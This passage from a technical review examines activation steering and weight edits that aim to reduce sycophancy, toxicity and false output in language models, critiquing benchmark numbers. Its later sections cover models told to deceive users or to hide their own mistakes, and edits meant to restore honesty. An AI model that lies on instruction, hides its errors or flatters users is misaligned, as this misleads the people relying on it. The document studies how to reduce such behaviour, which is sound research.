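This result is enough to reject the simplest form of the objection, that the edits make a model deny whatever the user says. It can't rule out a loss as small as the one Buchan found. If each true claim had a 14% chance of failing, all eight would still pass 29% of the time. The grading was also lenient. The grader, an OpenAI model that was given the edit behind each reply, checked whether the correct fact appeared anywhere in a saved excerpt, so a reply could pass even if it first disagreed with a true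 claim and then stated the right fact. Most excerpts stopped at 500 characters.

The probes also don't show that persona vectors are safer than a purpose-built one. Skeptic and the purpose-built vector both scored 16 after regrading. Skeptic had led 13 to 9 in an earlier round of grading by keyword, but the keyword program had marked correct answers as wrong, including one that plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4.

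The results on the philosophy questions are some evidence that neither model became contrarian. A contrarian model would pick the user's answer less than half the time, but Gemma went from 59.7% to about 50% and Qwen stayed above 60%.

The results for some other roles don't fit the idea that the vectors add disagreement. In Qwen, steering *away* from a role called Contrarian reduced sycophancy about as much as steering towards Devil's Advocate, but in Gemma, steering towards Contrarian reduced it. Vectors for agreeable roles, such as Peacekeeper, didn't reliably increase sycophancy in either model. The roles' names are therefore a poor guide to what the vectors do, and each vector needs to be tested separately on true statements.

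### Agreement that survives as hedging

Overt flattery may be easier to suppress than evasive agreement. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 420 everyday dilemmas, each with a well-reasoned reply and a sycophantic one, from which models must pick the better. Its categories of wrong choices include emotional framing, which reassures the user at the expense of the reasoning, and hedged sycophancy, which avoids open disagreement. In one example, a user who is burning out asks whether a manager is right that working late is the only way to show commitment. The hedged reply finds some truth in the manager's view and suggests a middle ground.

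Pandey and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector from 45 of the dilemmas and tested it in Qwen2.5-7B on another 45. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to about 76%. The share of errors that involved emotional framing fell from 46.7% to 18.2%, but the share that involved hedged sycophancy rose from 26.7% to 63.6%.

These are shares of a shrinking total. They correspond to the following numbers of errors:

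| Type of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional framing | 7 | 2 |
| Hedged sycophancy | 4 | 7 |
| Preference for a softer tone | 3 | 2 |
| Preference for polished writing | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

Hedged errors didn't fall and may have increased, but a difference of three errors is too small to show that the edit turned one kind of sycophancy into another. The benchmark also has models classify their own errors, which makes the distinction between types less reliable.

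Hedging may survive because most contrast pairs are all-or-nothing. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, used graded examples instead. They had a model rewrite an ordinary reply three times to make it steadily more sycophantic, and three times to make it steadily less so, which gave seven levels. The supposedly neutral replies in the middle already leaned towards sycophancy. A researcher who used them as the negative half of contrast pairs would therefore subtract some of the behaviour they were looking for.

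Bohacek and colleagues kept only the features of a Llama 3.1 8B sparse autoencoder whose average activation never fell from one level to the next. To suppress sycophancy, they set those features to zero or pushed them in the opposite direction. They report that this reduced sycophancy more than a system prompt instruction, persona vectors or autoencoder features from ordinary contrast pairs did.

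Their measure counts indirect answers as sycophantic, along with validating the user and accepting the user's framing, so a model that replaced flattery with hedging would still lose points. But the measure combines the three into a single score, which can improve even if the model hedges just as much.

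## Suppressing toxicity

Toxicity was an early target for activation editing because it is easy to measure. A classifier can score thousands of outputs without human help, and RealToxicityPrompts supplies about 99,000 prompts for a model to continue. Toxicity also often depends on single words, so researchers could look for the parts of a model that produce those words.

### Neurons that write toxic words

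Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found such parts in GPT-2 Medium. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed vector that belongs to neuron $i$ and $m_i$ is how active the neuron is on the current token. The dot product of $v_i$ with a word's embedding shows how much the neuron raises that word's probability, so a researcher can list the words a neuron promotes without running the model.

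Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, labelled toxic or non-toxic, and searched for neurons whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Several of these vectors promoted swearwords, and others promoted insults such as "delusional" and "arrogant" or words of contempt such as "disgrace" and "coward". Subtracting one of the vectors at the last layer changed the model's most likely continuation of "Holy" from a swearword to "Cow".

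On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke very toxic text, subtracting that one vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, lowered it to 0.208. DPO barely changed the weights, and the toxic neurons remained but were less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had learned during DPO to bypass these neurons, and showed that reactivating them brought the toxic behaviour back.

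Changes in the most toxic neurons explain only part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took copies of four models from before DPO and set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their activity levels after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and 17% in Mistral-7B, but only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half moved the activations away from toxicity, and the others moved them towards it.

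Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO with an edit that shifts many neurons slightly, depending on whether each neuron's vector points towards or away from the toxicity probe. The table gives toxicity scores on the same 1,199 prompts, using the weakest edit setting they list.

| Model | No edit | Probe direction subtracted | DPO | Distributed edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.203 |
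| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 0.125 |

The distributed edit matched or beat DPO in all four models, but it degraded ordinary text more. Yang and colleagues had the models continue Wikipedia sentences and measured the overlap with the real continuations. The edit lowered the overlap by 5 to 13%, while DPO kept it within 2% of the original.

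### Damping neurons by how well they detect toxicity

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) introduced AurA, which also edits many neurons at once. AurA is the original version of the damping rule described earlier, which multiplies a neuron's output by 2(1 − AUROC) if its AUROC is above a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Suau and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 and computed each AUROC from the neuron's highest value in each of 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments.

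Suppose that a neuron's highest values are 3.1 and 1.8 on two toxic comments, and 2.0, 1.1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 on five harmless ones. The toxic comment has the higher value in nine of the ten possible pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment, so the AUROC is 0.9 and the multiplier is 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. From then on, the neuron's values are multiplied by 0.2, so 3.0 becomes 0.6. This is close to the strongest damping in the models that Suau and colleagues tested, where the lowest multipliers were roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

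The multiplier can be written into the weights. It must be proportional to the AUROC. When Suau and colleagues set every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 to zero in MPT-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6 to more than 1,000. Multiplying all these neurons by one constant failed in the same way. Damping random neurons made the text worse and left toxicity almost unchanged.

The toxicity figures below are the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic.

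| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.96 |

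AurA isn't the best choice for every model. In Mistral-7B, zeroing a carefully chosen number of neurons lowered toxicity to 0.103 and raised perplexity slightly less than AurA did. AurA's advantage is that it doesn't require a search for the right number of neurons.

Perplexity understates how much the edit harms the model. Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA, a trivia test, fell from 38.2% to 22.7%. Part of the drop comes from strict grading, because the edited model tends to answer in full sentences, such as "The Orioles come from Baltimore", where the original wrote "Baltimore". Counting such answers as correct still leaves a loss of about 9 points. People who compared pairs of continuations found the edited one less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%, but they also found it less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, the edited text was less coherent half the time.

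Shaik et al. (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, argue that methods like AurA confuse neurons that detect toxicity with neurons that generate it. AurA scores neurons while the model reads toxic comments, so a high AUROC is evidence only that a neuron detects toxicity. The drop in toxic output shows that some of these neurons also contribute to generation, or feed others that do, but we can't tell from it how many are damped for no benefit. Shaik et al. propose editing the model's output layer instead.

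Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to models that take images and text, and found that the choice of scoring data matters a great deal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, multipliers computed from text alone and multipliers computed from image-and-text examples both cut the rate of harmful replies from 44% to 6%. But the text-only multipliers shortened 161 of 313 replies to under 50 tokens, compared with three for the image-and-text multipliers. The text-only multipliers also kept 79% of the model's score on a general test of image understanding, compared with 93% for the image-and-text multipliers.

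The fall from 44% to 6% was measured on much more than abusive language. The test includes requests for financial advice, where the harmful rate fell from 44% to 0%, and medical advice, where it fell from 52% to 4%. The examples used to score the neurons covered many kinds of policy violation, so the edit probably suppresses harmful content in general.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

AurA changes the same neurons by the same proportion on every token, including harmless ones. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tried a more selective edit with sparse autoencoder features. They fed a string of profane and derogatory words through the autoencoder, noted which features activated, and subtracted those features' directions from the residual stream.

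Subtracting one feature's direction from every token brought GPT-2 Small's toxicity close to zero, but at the strengths that did this, almost none of its text was fluent. Gemma-2-2B stayed fluent under the same edit. Goyal and colleagues also tried subtracting the direction only from tokens on which a toxic feature was active. In GPT-2, this reduced toxicity less than editing every token, which is expected at equal strength because the selective edit changes fewer tokens. A fairer comparison would set the strength of each edit so that both damage the model equally.

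Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, made that comparison. Their method, DSAS, adds a gate to an existing edit. If $T(h)$ is the activation after ordinary steering, DSAS uses

$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

where $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that a small classifier computes for each token at each layer. When the edit adds a vector, so that $T(h) = h + \alpha v$, this simplifies to $h' = h + g\,\alpha v$. With a coefficient of −3, a harmless word with a gate of 0.05 shifts by −0.15 and an insult with a gate of 0.9 shifts by −2.7.

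Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the classifier on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. To limit overfitting to so few examples, they first reduce each activation to five principal components. They train on the average activation of each sentence because the words that make a sentence toxic aren't labelled, but they apply the classifier to individual tokens.

They tested the edits on a separate set of prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. For each method, they picked the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%.

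| Edit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| The same with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| The same with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive activation addition with the DSAS gate raised perplexity from 10.66 to 11.02 and lowered MMLU accuracy from 74.2% to 73.0%. Both changes were almost the same without the gate, so the gate suppresses more toxicity with about the same loss of general performance. The absolute figures are somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because the steering strengths were chosen using toxicity measured on the test prompts.

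To show the difference between ordinary steering and DSAS without offensive text, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from the topic of bananas. Given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model continued the story with DSAS but drifted into a passage about computer code with ordinary steering.

### Where toxicity sits in the model

An edit could leave most layers unchanged if toxicity were confined to a few. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) looked for such layers in five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They ran each model on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts. For each attention and feed-forward block, they compared the average activations on the two sets of prompts and added up the absolute differences. They classed the blocks with the largest totals as toxic.

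The parts of the network linked to toxicity varied from model to model. The feed-forward blocks of layers 1 to 5 scored highly in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the attention blocks in the later layers did in Gemma-2-2B. A second method, based on gradients, pointed to the first seven layers of TinyLlama but to layers 19 to 23 of Llama-3.2-3B. The first method's formula doesn't divide by a block's usual level of activity, so blocks with large activations could score highly for any contrast, even one unrelated to toxicity.

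Beniwal and Singh tested two edits on the selected blocks. One scales down a block's whole output while the model runs. They report that it reduced toxicity by 25% on average, but their detailed results for it cover only perplexity. Those results are hard to interpret because even the unedited Gemma's perplexity on one dataset ranges from 7.65 to 32.46 between test runs, so small changes mean little. Some increases are too large to be noise, however. Scaling Llama-3.2-3B's feed-forward blocks raised its perplexity from about 13 to 135, and a version meant to be gentler, which adapts the scaling to each block, raised it to 139.

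The second edit changes the weights. If $k$ is a block's average input on toxic text and $\delta$ is the difference between the toxic and neutral averages, the edited block computes

$$W'x = Wx - \alpha\,\delta\,\frac{k\cdot x}{\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

The size of the correction depends on $k\cdot x$, so an input similar to $k$ gets the full correction and an input orthogonal to $k$ gets none. Beniwal and Singh expect neutral text to be orthogonal to $k$, but this is doubtful because average activations usually lie far from zero. Toxic and neutral inputs therefore tend to share a large common component, and $k\cdot x$ will often be large for both.

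The table gives the share of outputs that two moderation models, LlamaGuard and PolyGuard, flagged as unsafe before and after the weight edit. Beniwal and Singh chose these cases to represent good, average and bad settings.

| Model | Blocks edited | Strength | LlamaGuard | PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2 | 0.4% → 0.0% | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 5 | 2.2% → 1.0% | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
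| TinyLlama-1.1B | 10 | 2 | 4.4% → 3.0% | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 5 | 2.6% → 2.6% | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 20 | 2.2% → 0.0% | 39.8% → 0.0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

The last row has the best toxicity scores in the table, but the model was writing gibberish. The same strong setting raised Gemma's perplexity to 1,745 and its PolyGuard rate by 21 points, so a broken model can score either well or badly on a toxicity test.

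### Overt and implicit toxicity

Overt toxicity uses slurs, threats or insults, while implicit toxicity can be polite, as in a claim that most members of some group are poor because they don't value education. The ToxiGen dataset contains 274,000 machine-generated statements, most of which avoid offensive words.

The edits described so far were built mainly from overt examples. Goyal and colleagues found their features with a list of rude words, and most of the words that Yang and colleagues' probes promoted were swearwords. Suau and colleagues tested AurA on HONEST, a benchmark of hurtful sentence completions about people. The rate of hurtful completions fell in all seven models, including from 0.246 to 0.153 in Falcon-7B, but HONEST identifies hurtful completions by matching words against a list. Wang and colleagues describe their tests as mainly about explicit toxicity.

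Results from a related method suggest that implicit toxicity is harder to suppress. *DExperts* (2021) raises the probability of next words preferred by a model trained on harmless text and lowers the probability of those preferred by a model trained on toxic text. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, applied it to GPT-2 Small. All of the model's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts counted as safe, compared with 98.5% for prompts from ToxiGen, which focuses on implicit toxicity.

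The gap is small, and the comparison is imperfect. The ToxiGen continuations could be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which left more room for toxic text. But Surana and colleagues scored the outputs with Perspective API, and toxicity classifiers are worse at detecting implicit hate, so the true failure rate could be much higher than 1.5%. In Siu and colleagues' benchmark, which includes ToxiGen statements, edits aimed at bias also produced little improvement. The evidence that activation edits work is therefore good for overt toxicity but weak for implicit toxicity.

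### Bias and disagreement among toxicity classifiers

All these results depend on automatic classifiers, and their labels differ widely. When Suau and colleagues ran eight classifiers on the same text, Perspective API labelled 55.7% of it toxic, while the others ranged from 6.0% to 87.8%. The closest match to Perspective labelled 41.2% toxic and had an agreement score of 0.66 with it, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five others scored 0.15 or less, including one at 0.01.

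LlamaGuard and PolyGuard can give opposite results for the same edit. When Beniwal and Singh edited only the attention blocks of TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B, scores improved on LlamaGuard, but the unsafe rate on PolyGuard rose by 4.6 and 3.6 points. They suggest that PolyGuard, unlike LlamaGuard, also penalises refusals and evasive replies.

Some of the classifiers' errors follow a pattern. Perspective API is known to produce many false positives and to react strongly to swearwords and words for identity groups, so Suau and colleagues added human ratings. Sap and colleagues showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers are more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. *DExperts* warns that a mismatch between what is toxic and what a classifier labels toxic can bias models built with that classifier, and gives reclaimed slurs as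 a case that future systems should handle.

This bias can affect the edit as well as its score. Suppose annotators too often labelled harmless training comments in a dialect as toxic. A neuron that responds to the dialect would then get an AUROC above 0.5, and AurA would damp it. If the classifier that scores the outputs has the same bias, the edited model's reduced use of the dialect would look like a reduction in toxicity.

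### Quoting and discussing abuse

Toxicity scores, perplexity on Wikipedia and MMLU accuracy don't show whether an edited model can still label an abusive message for a moderator, translate one for a journalist, or write in a minority dialect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap when they point out that their edited models' low refusal rate doesn't measure errors on harmless discussion of sensitive topics.

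Indirect evidence suggests that these edits would make models worse at quoting toxic text. Suau and colleagues measured the edited models' perplexity on toxic comments, which is higher when a model gives the text a lower probability. It doubled from 197 to 398 in MPT-7B and rose from 57 to more than 3,800 in Llama 2. They present this as a success because the models have become less likely to write such text, but a model that gives abusive words a very low probability will also tend to avoid them when it should quote them accurately. Models are good at copying, so having the quotation in the prompt may partly counteract this, and the size of the effect needs a direct test.

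AurA could make the model worse at recognising abuse, because it damps the neurons that best distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones. The loss might be small, since many other neurons and the attention heads carry related information. Comparing the model's accuracy as a moderator before and after the edit would show how much it loses, if anything.

A gate such as DSAS protects unrelated text but may not protect harmless text that resembles abuse. Its classifier responds to tokens that look toxic, and a quoted insult looks much like an original one. To prevent this, the harmless sentences used to train the gate would have to include reports, quotations and discussions of abuse, along with harmless text in the dialects that classifiers tend to misclassify.

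### Chat models

Most of the large reductions above come from models that had no safety training. Chat models usually start from a much lower rate, which makes an edit's benefit hard to measure. The unsafe rates that Beniwal and Singh report are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 outputs per test. If so, LlamaGuard's "complete elimination" of unsafe text in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B was a drop from two outputs to none, and Llama-3.2-3B's count fell from 11 to 5. Both changes could be due to chance.

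A standard formula gives the number of outputs needed from each version of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from a rate of $p_1$ to $p_2$:

$$n \approx 7.8\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting that the toxicity rate has halved takes about 80 outputs if it fell from 40% to 20%, but nearly 12,000 if it fell from 0.4% to 0.2%.

Not every chat model has low toxicity before its activations are edited. Falcon-7B-instruct scored 0.385 on Suau and colleagues' toxicity test, about the same as the original Falcon-7B. AurA lowered the instruct model's score to 0.175. Instruction training alone evidently does little to prevent toxic continuations.

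An edit can also reduce toxicity more when the instructions are hostile. When Suau and colleagues told Falcon-7B-instruct to complete the text without saying anything nice, its toxicity rose to 0.684, and AurA brought it down to 0.272. Under this instruction, the unedited model wrote that giraffes are stupid, while the edited one wrote that they are large, hoofed mammals. AurA was much less effective when the instruction asked for the style of a "combative, unethical, and foolish" person, which raised toxicity to 0.767. AurA lowered it only to 0.697. Suau and colleagues suggest that the comments used to score the neurons contained toxicity but not necessarily foolishness or a lack of ethics, so the edit left those traits largely unchanged.

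## Suppressing misinformation

Researchers can rarely identify a false statement from its wording, so they have to compare it with the facts or with other answers from the same model. Studies often use one word, such as "truthfulness" or "hallucination", for failures that need different comparisons.

### Four kinds of false output

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. It may be repeating a common misconception, or it may have invented an answer because it never learned the right one. It may answer Canberra to a plain question but Sydney when its instructions give it a reason to mislead. Or a user may have asked for a story about a traveller who gets the capital wrong, in which case the model should write Sydney.

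| Failure | Suitable measure | What the measure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a common misconception | TruthfulQA | The answer with the facts, plus whether it is informative |
| Inventing facts | Open-answer quizzes such as TriviaQA | The answer with an answer key |
| Stating what the model represents as false | MASK, especially scenarios that reward lying without ordering it | The answer with the one the model gives when nothing pushes it to lie |
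| Writing false content on request | LIARS' BENCH, AI Liar and the parts of MASK that ask for falsehoods | The same, plus whether the model still helps with legitimate fiction |

The last two overlap, because a model that follows an instruction to lie about a fact it has learned does both. An edit can still affect them differently, as the results below show.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes honesty from knowledge, and notes that TruthfulQA mainly measures factual correctness. It treats dishonesty as a failure to report what the model has learned, not a gap in its knowledge. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) uses "hallucination" for answers that are unfaithful to a supplied passage, and tests for it with questions whose passages have been altered. A faithful answer to an altered passage can be false, so an edit that improves this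 score could lower a score for factual accuracy.

### Shifting attention heads towards true answers

Inference-time intervention, which began this line of work in 2023, targeted misconceptions. Li and colleagues probed LLaMA-7B's attention heads on TruthfulQA answers. Probes on many heads performed at chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. In the main experiments, they shifted the activations of the 48 best heads at every token the model generated.

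Shifting heads along the difference between the average true and false activations raised the combined score for truth and informativeness from 30.5% to 42.3%. Shifting them along the probes' own directions raised it only to 34.8%, even though those directions classified best. Random directions gave 31.2%.

The next table covers LLaMA-7B and two instruction-trained versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. The combined score is the truthful score multiplied by the informative score, so dividing it by the truthful score gives the informative score. Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, measures how well the model predicts ordinary web text, and lower is better.

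| Model | Truthful | Informative | Combined | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 97% → 89% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

A reply of "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so part of the gain may come from the models declining to answer more often. In LLaMA-7B, uninformative replies rose by about 8 points, which could account for nearly half of the 17.5-point gain in truthfulness. In Alpaca, they rose by less than 2 points while truthfulness rose by 34, so almost all of that gain must come from better answers.

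The seemingly small increases in cross-entropy correspond to a 38% rise in perplexity for LLaMA-7B and a doubling for Vicuna. Stronger edits eventually lowered the combined score as well, because the models gave more non-answers.

Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, gave LLaMA-7B a higher combined score than the edit did (49.5% compared with 43.5%), and using both gave 51.4%. In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests how the model ranks the answers, the edit raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

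### Whether the gain carries over

Li and colleagues reused the TruthfulQA directions on three other tests without retuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains are encouraging, but they don't show whether the model would invent fewer facts in its own writing, because it only had to rank supplied answers in all three tests. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to be ranked against the true one.

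*Don't Lose Focus* later found much larger side effects when it applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's combined TruthfulQA score rose from 46.1% to 66.8%, but its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 29.1% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%, and from 75.2% to 20.6% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Those losses are larger than the original method would cause. The researchers edited every head instead of a selected few, and chose the strength that gave the best steering score. They also averaged the ARC and GSM8K results over four edits, three of which targeted other behaviours, such as power-seeking. Edits can also avoid large losses. The paper's own method, which limits how far an edit diverts attention from important tokens, scored 65.9% on TruthfulQA, 65.0% on ARC and 66.6% on GSM8K.

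Sun and colleagues' broken edit scored well on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, and a seriously damaged model can also score well on the version with written answers. In this comparison, the method with the highest score (81.6%) left the model averaging 15.8% on ARC, which is worse than guessing.

Other work has tried to improve the method by changing where and when it acts. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that a uniform shift can turn correct answers into wrong ones, and gets better results by leaving correct generations unchanged. *REAL* (2025) chooses the heads differently, and the heads it selected on TruthfulQA also improved accuracy on two other question sets, MQuAKE and CLUTRR. This is better evidence of transfer than a gain on TruthfulQA alone.

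Scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the judge. *REAL* used GPT-5-mini as the judge and reports that under 30% of the steered Llama 2 answers were informative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) used a judge trained for TruthfulQA and reports that over 96% of the steered Llama 3 answers were informative. It also reports a gain of about 17% in the combined score. The models and methods differ too, but a gap this large makes it unwise to rank methods across papers.

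These directions also may not represent truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that truth probes can fail when a statement is merely negated, which suggests that the probes may rely on a confound.

### Editing weights to resist orders to lie

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses false content that a prompt demands. Its method uses activations to choose which weights to change. The smallest version needs 25 general-knowledge questions, each with one instruction to answer falsely and one to answer truthfully.

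For each input $j$ to a weight matrix, they measure its average activity under the false instructions, $\bar n_j^F$, and under the truthful ones, $\bar n_j^T$. The score of a weight $W_{ij}$ is

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{r\,\bar n_j^F - \bar n_j^T}{1+r}$$

With $r = 0.37$, the score is positive only if the input is more than 2.7 times as active under the false instructions. For example, activities of 6 and 2 give a positive score, but 5 and 2 don't. The method then weakens, deletes or reverses the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix. Most of that 4% has no effect, since under 1% of the weights belong to inputs with a positive score.

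The main baseline was contrastive activation addition at a single layer, with a vector derived from the same 25 questions. The table shows how often each model answered honestly on LIARS' BENCH, where the system prompt instructs the model to deceive the user about a fact.

| Model | Unedited | Prompt asking for honesty | Single-layer steering | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 87.7% |
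| Phi-4-mini | 68.4% | 81.7% | 78.1% | 90.8% |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.9% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 94.4% |

The paper's results for a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, contradict each other. The weight edit is 3.4 points ahead of the honesty prompt in the main results but at least 9 points behind it in the analysis of model size. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that the edit's lead over the best alternative is statistically significant in three of the five models.

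The weight edit had a clearer advantage over steering when instructions to lie came in a new format, such as inside a retrieved document or a multiple-choice question. The researchers built each edit from 200 pairs in one format and tested it on the others. On average, the models answered honestly 95.8% of the time with the weight edit and 83.4% with steering. In Llama, the worst combination of formats gave 89.4% with the weight edit and 15.4% with steering. The weight edit acts on many layers and the steering on one, so the comparison can't show that weights are a better place to intervene than activations. In multi-turn conversations, the weight edit made Phi and Falcon less honest.

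The method also needs more data than its 25 pairs. The researchers chose the prompts and strength for each model by testing 30 or more configurations, which took about 22,000 replies per model. The steering baseline took about 11,000.

### Obedience rather than dishonesty

The edit didn't make models more honest in general. Scores hardly changed in the MASK scenarios that give a model an incentive to lie without ordering it to, or in the LIARS' BENCH scenarios where honesty has negative consequences.

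Edits built from requests for fiction or honest mistakes reduced lying on new questions by 22.2 and 18.3 points, while edits built from explicit orders to lie reduced it by 13.5. The method seems to find weights that help the model follow an instruction to state something false, whatever the reason for the instruction. If it had found an intention to deceive, the explicit orders should have worked best.

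Legitimate requests can contain the same kind of instruction. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues wrote 150 requests for stories, role-play and counterfactuals that involved a false claim. After the edit, compliance fell by 29 percentage points in Llama and by 8 to 12 points in three other models. When the models didn't comply, they corrected the claim or had the character admit it was false, and they rarely refused. In role-play, Llama's compliance fell from 98% to 54%. Llama's edit came from prompts framed as fiction, which probably made the loss of compliance worse, but single-layer steering also lowered Llama's compliance by 33 points without using any fiction prompts.

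The edit also lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.4 points on average and accuracy on an instruction-following test by 6.2 points.

### Honesty steering in open-ended answers

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested honesty in longer answers and much larger models. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a role and told it that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asked about it. The system prompt ended by telling the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. Answers that omitted the mistake counted as dishonest.

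The researchers fitted a logistic classifier to the model's own honest and dishonest responses in 50 such scenarios. They used its direction in three ways. One adds the same vector to every token. The others edit only tokens whose projection $\rho$ onto the direction falls below the classifier's boundary $m$. "Target" steering moves those tokens to a fixed value on the honest side, while "mirror" steering reflects them across the boundary:

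$$\rho' = \rho + 2\alpha(m-\rho) \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

With a boundary of 1 and $\alpha = 1$, a token at −1 moves to 3, a token at 0.9 moves only to 1.1, and a token at 2 does not move.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty, 0–100 | Coherence, 0–100 | MASK | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest, no edit | 93 | 95 | – | – |
| Told to deflect, no edit | 24 | 94 | – | – |
| Same vector for every token | 75 | 89 | 77.1% | about 69% |
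| Target | 77 | 87 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 75.5% | 78.9% |
| No edit, benchmark's own prompts | – | – | 53.6% | 82.2% |

The loss of coherence was modest partly because Herbster and colleagues only considered settings that kept at least 90% of the honest model's coherence. Other abilities declined more. Target steering lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, more than adding the same vector everywhere did, because tokens in ordinary questions often fell on the dishonest side of Llama's boundary. Mirror steering moved these tokens less and lowered the score by about 3 points. In a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the simple vector restored the most honesty, scoring 80, compared with 66 for target steering and 54 for mirror steering.

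Editing only the response tokens raised Llama's honesty score to about 40, roughly half of what two of the methods reached when they also edited the prompt tokens. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from changing how the model processes the instruction to deflect. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues likewise found that their edit acts mainly while the model processes the instruction to lie.

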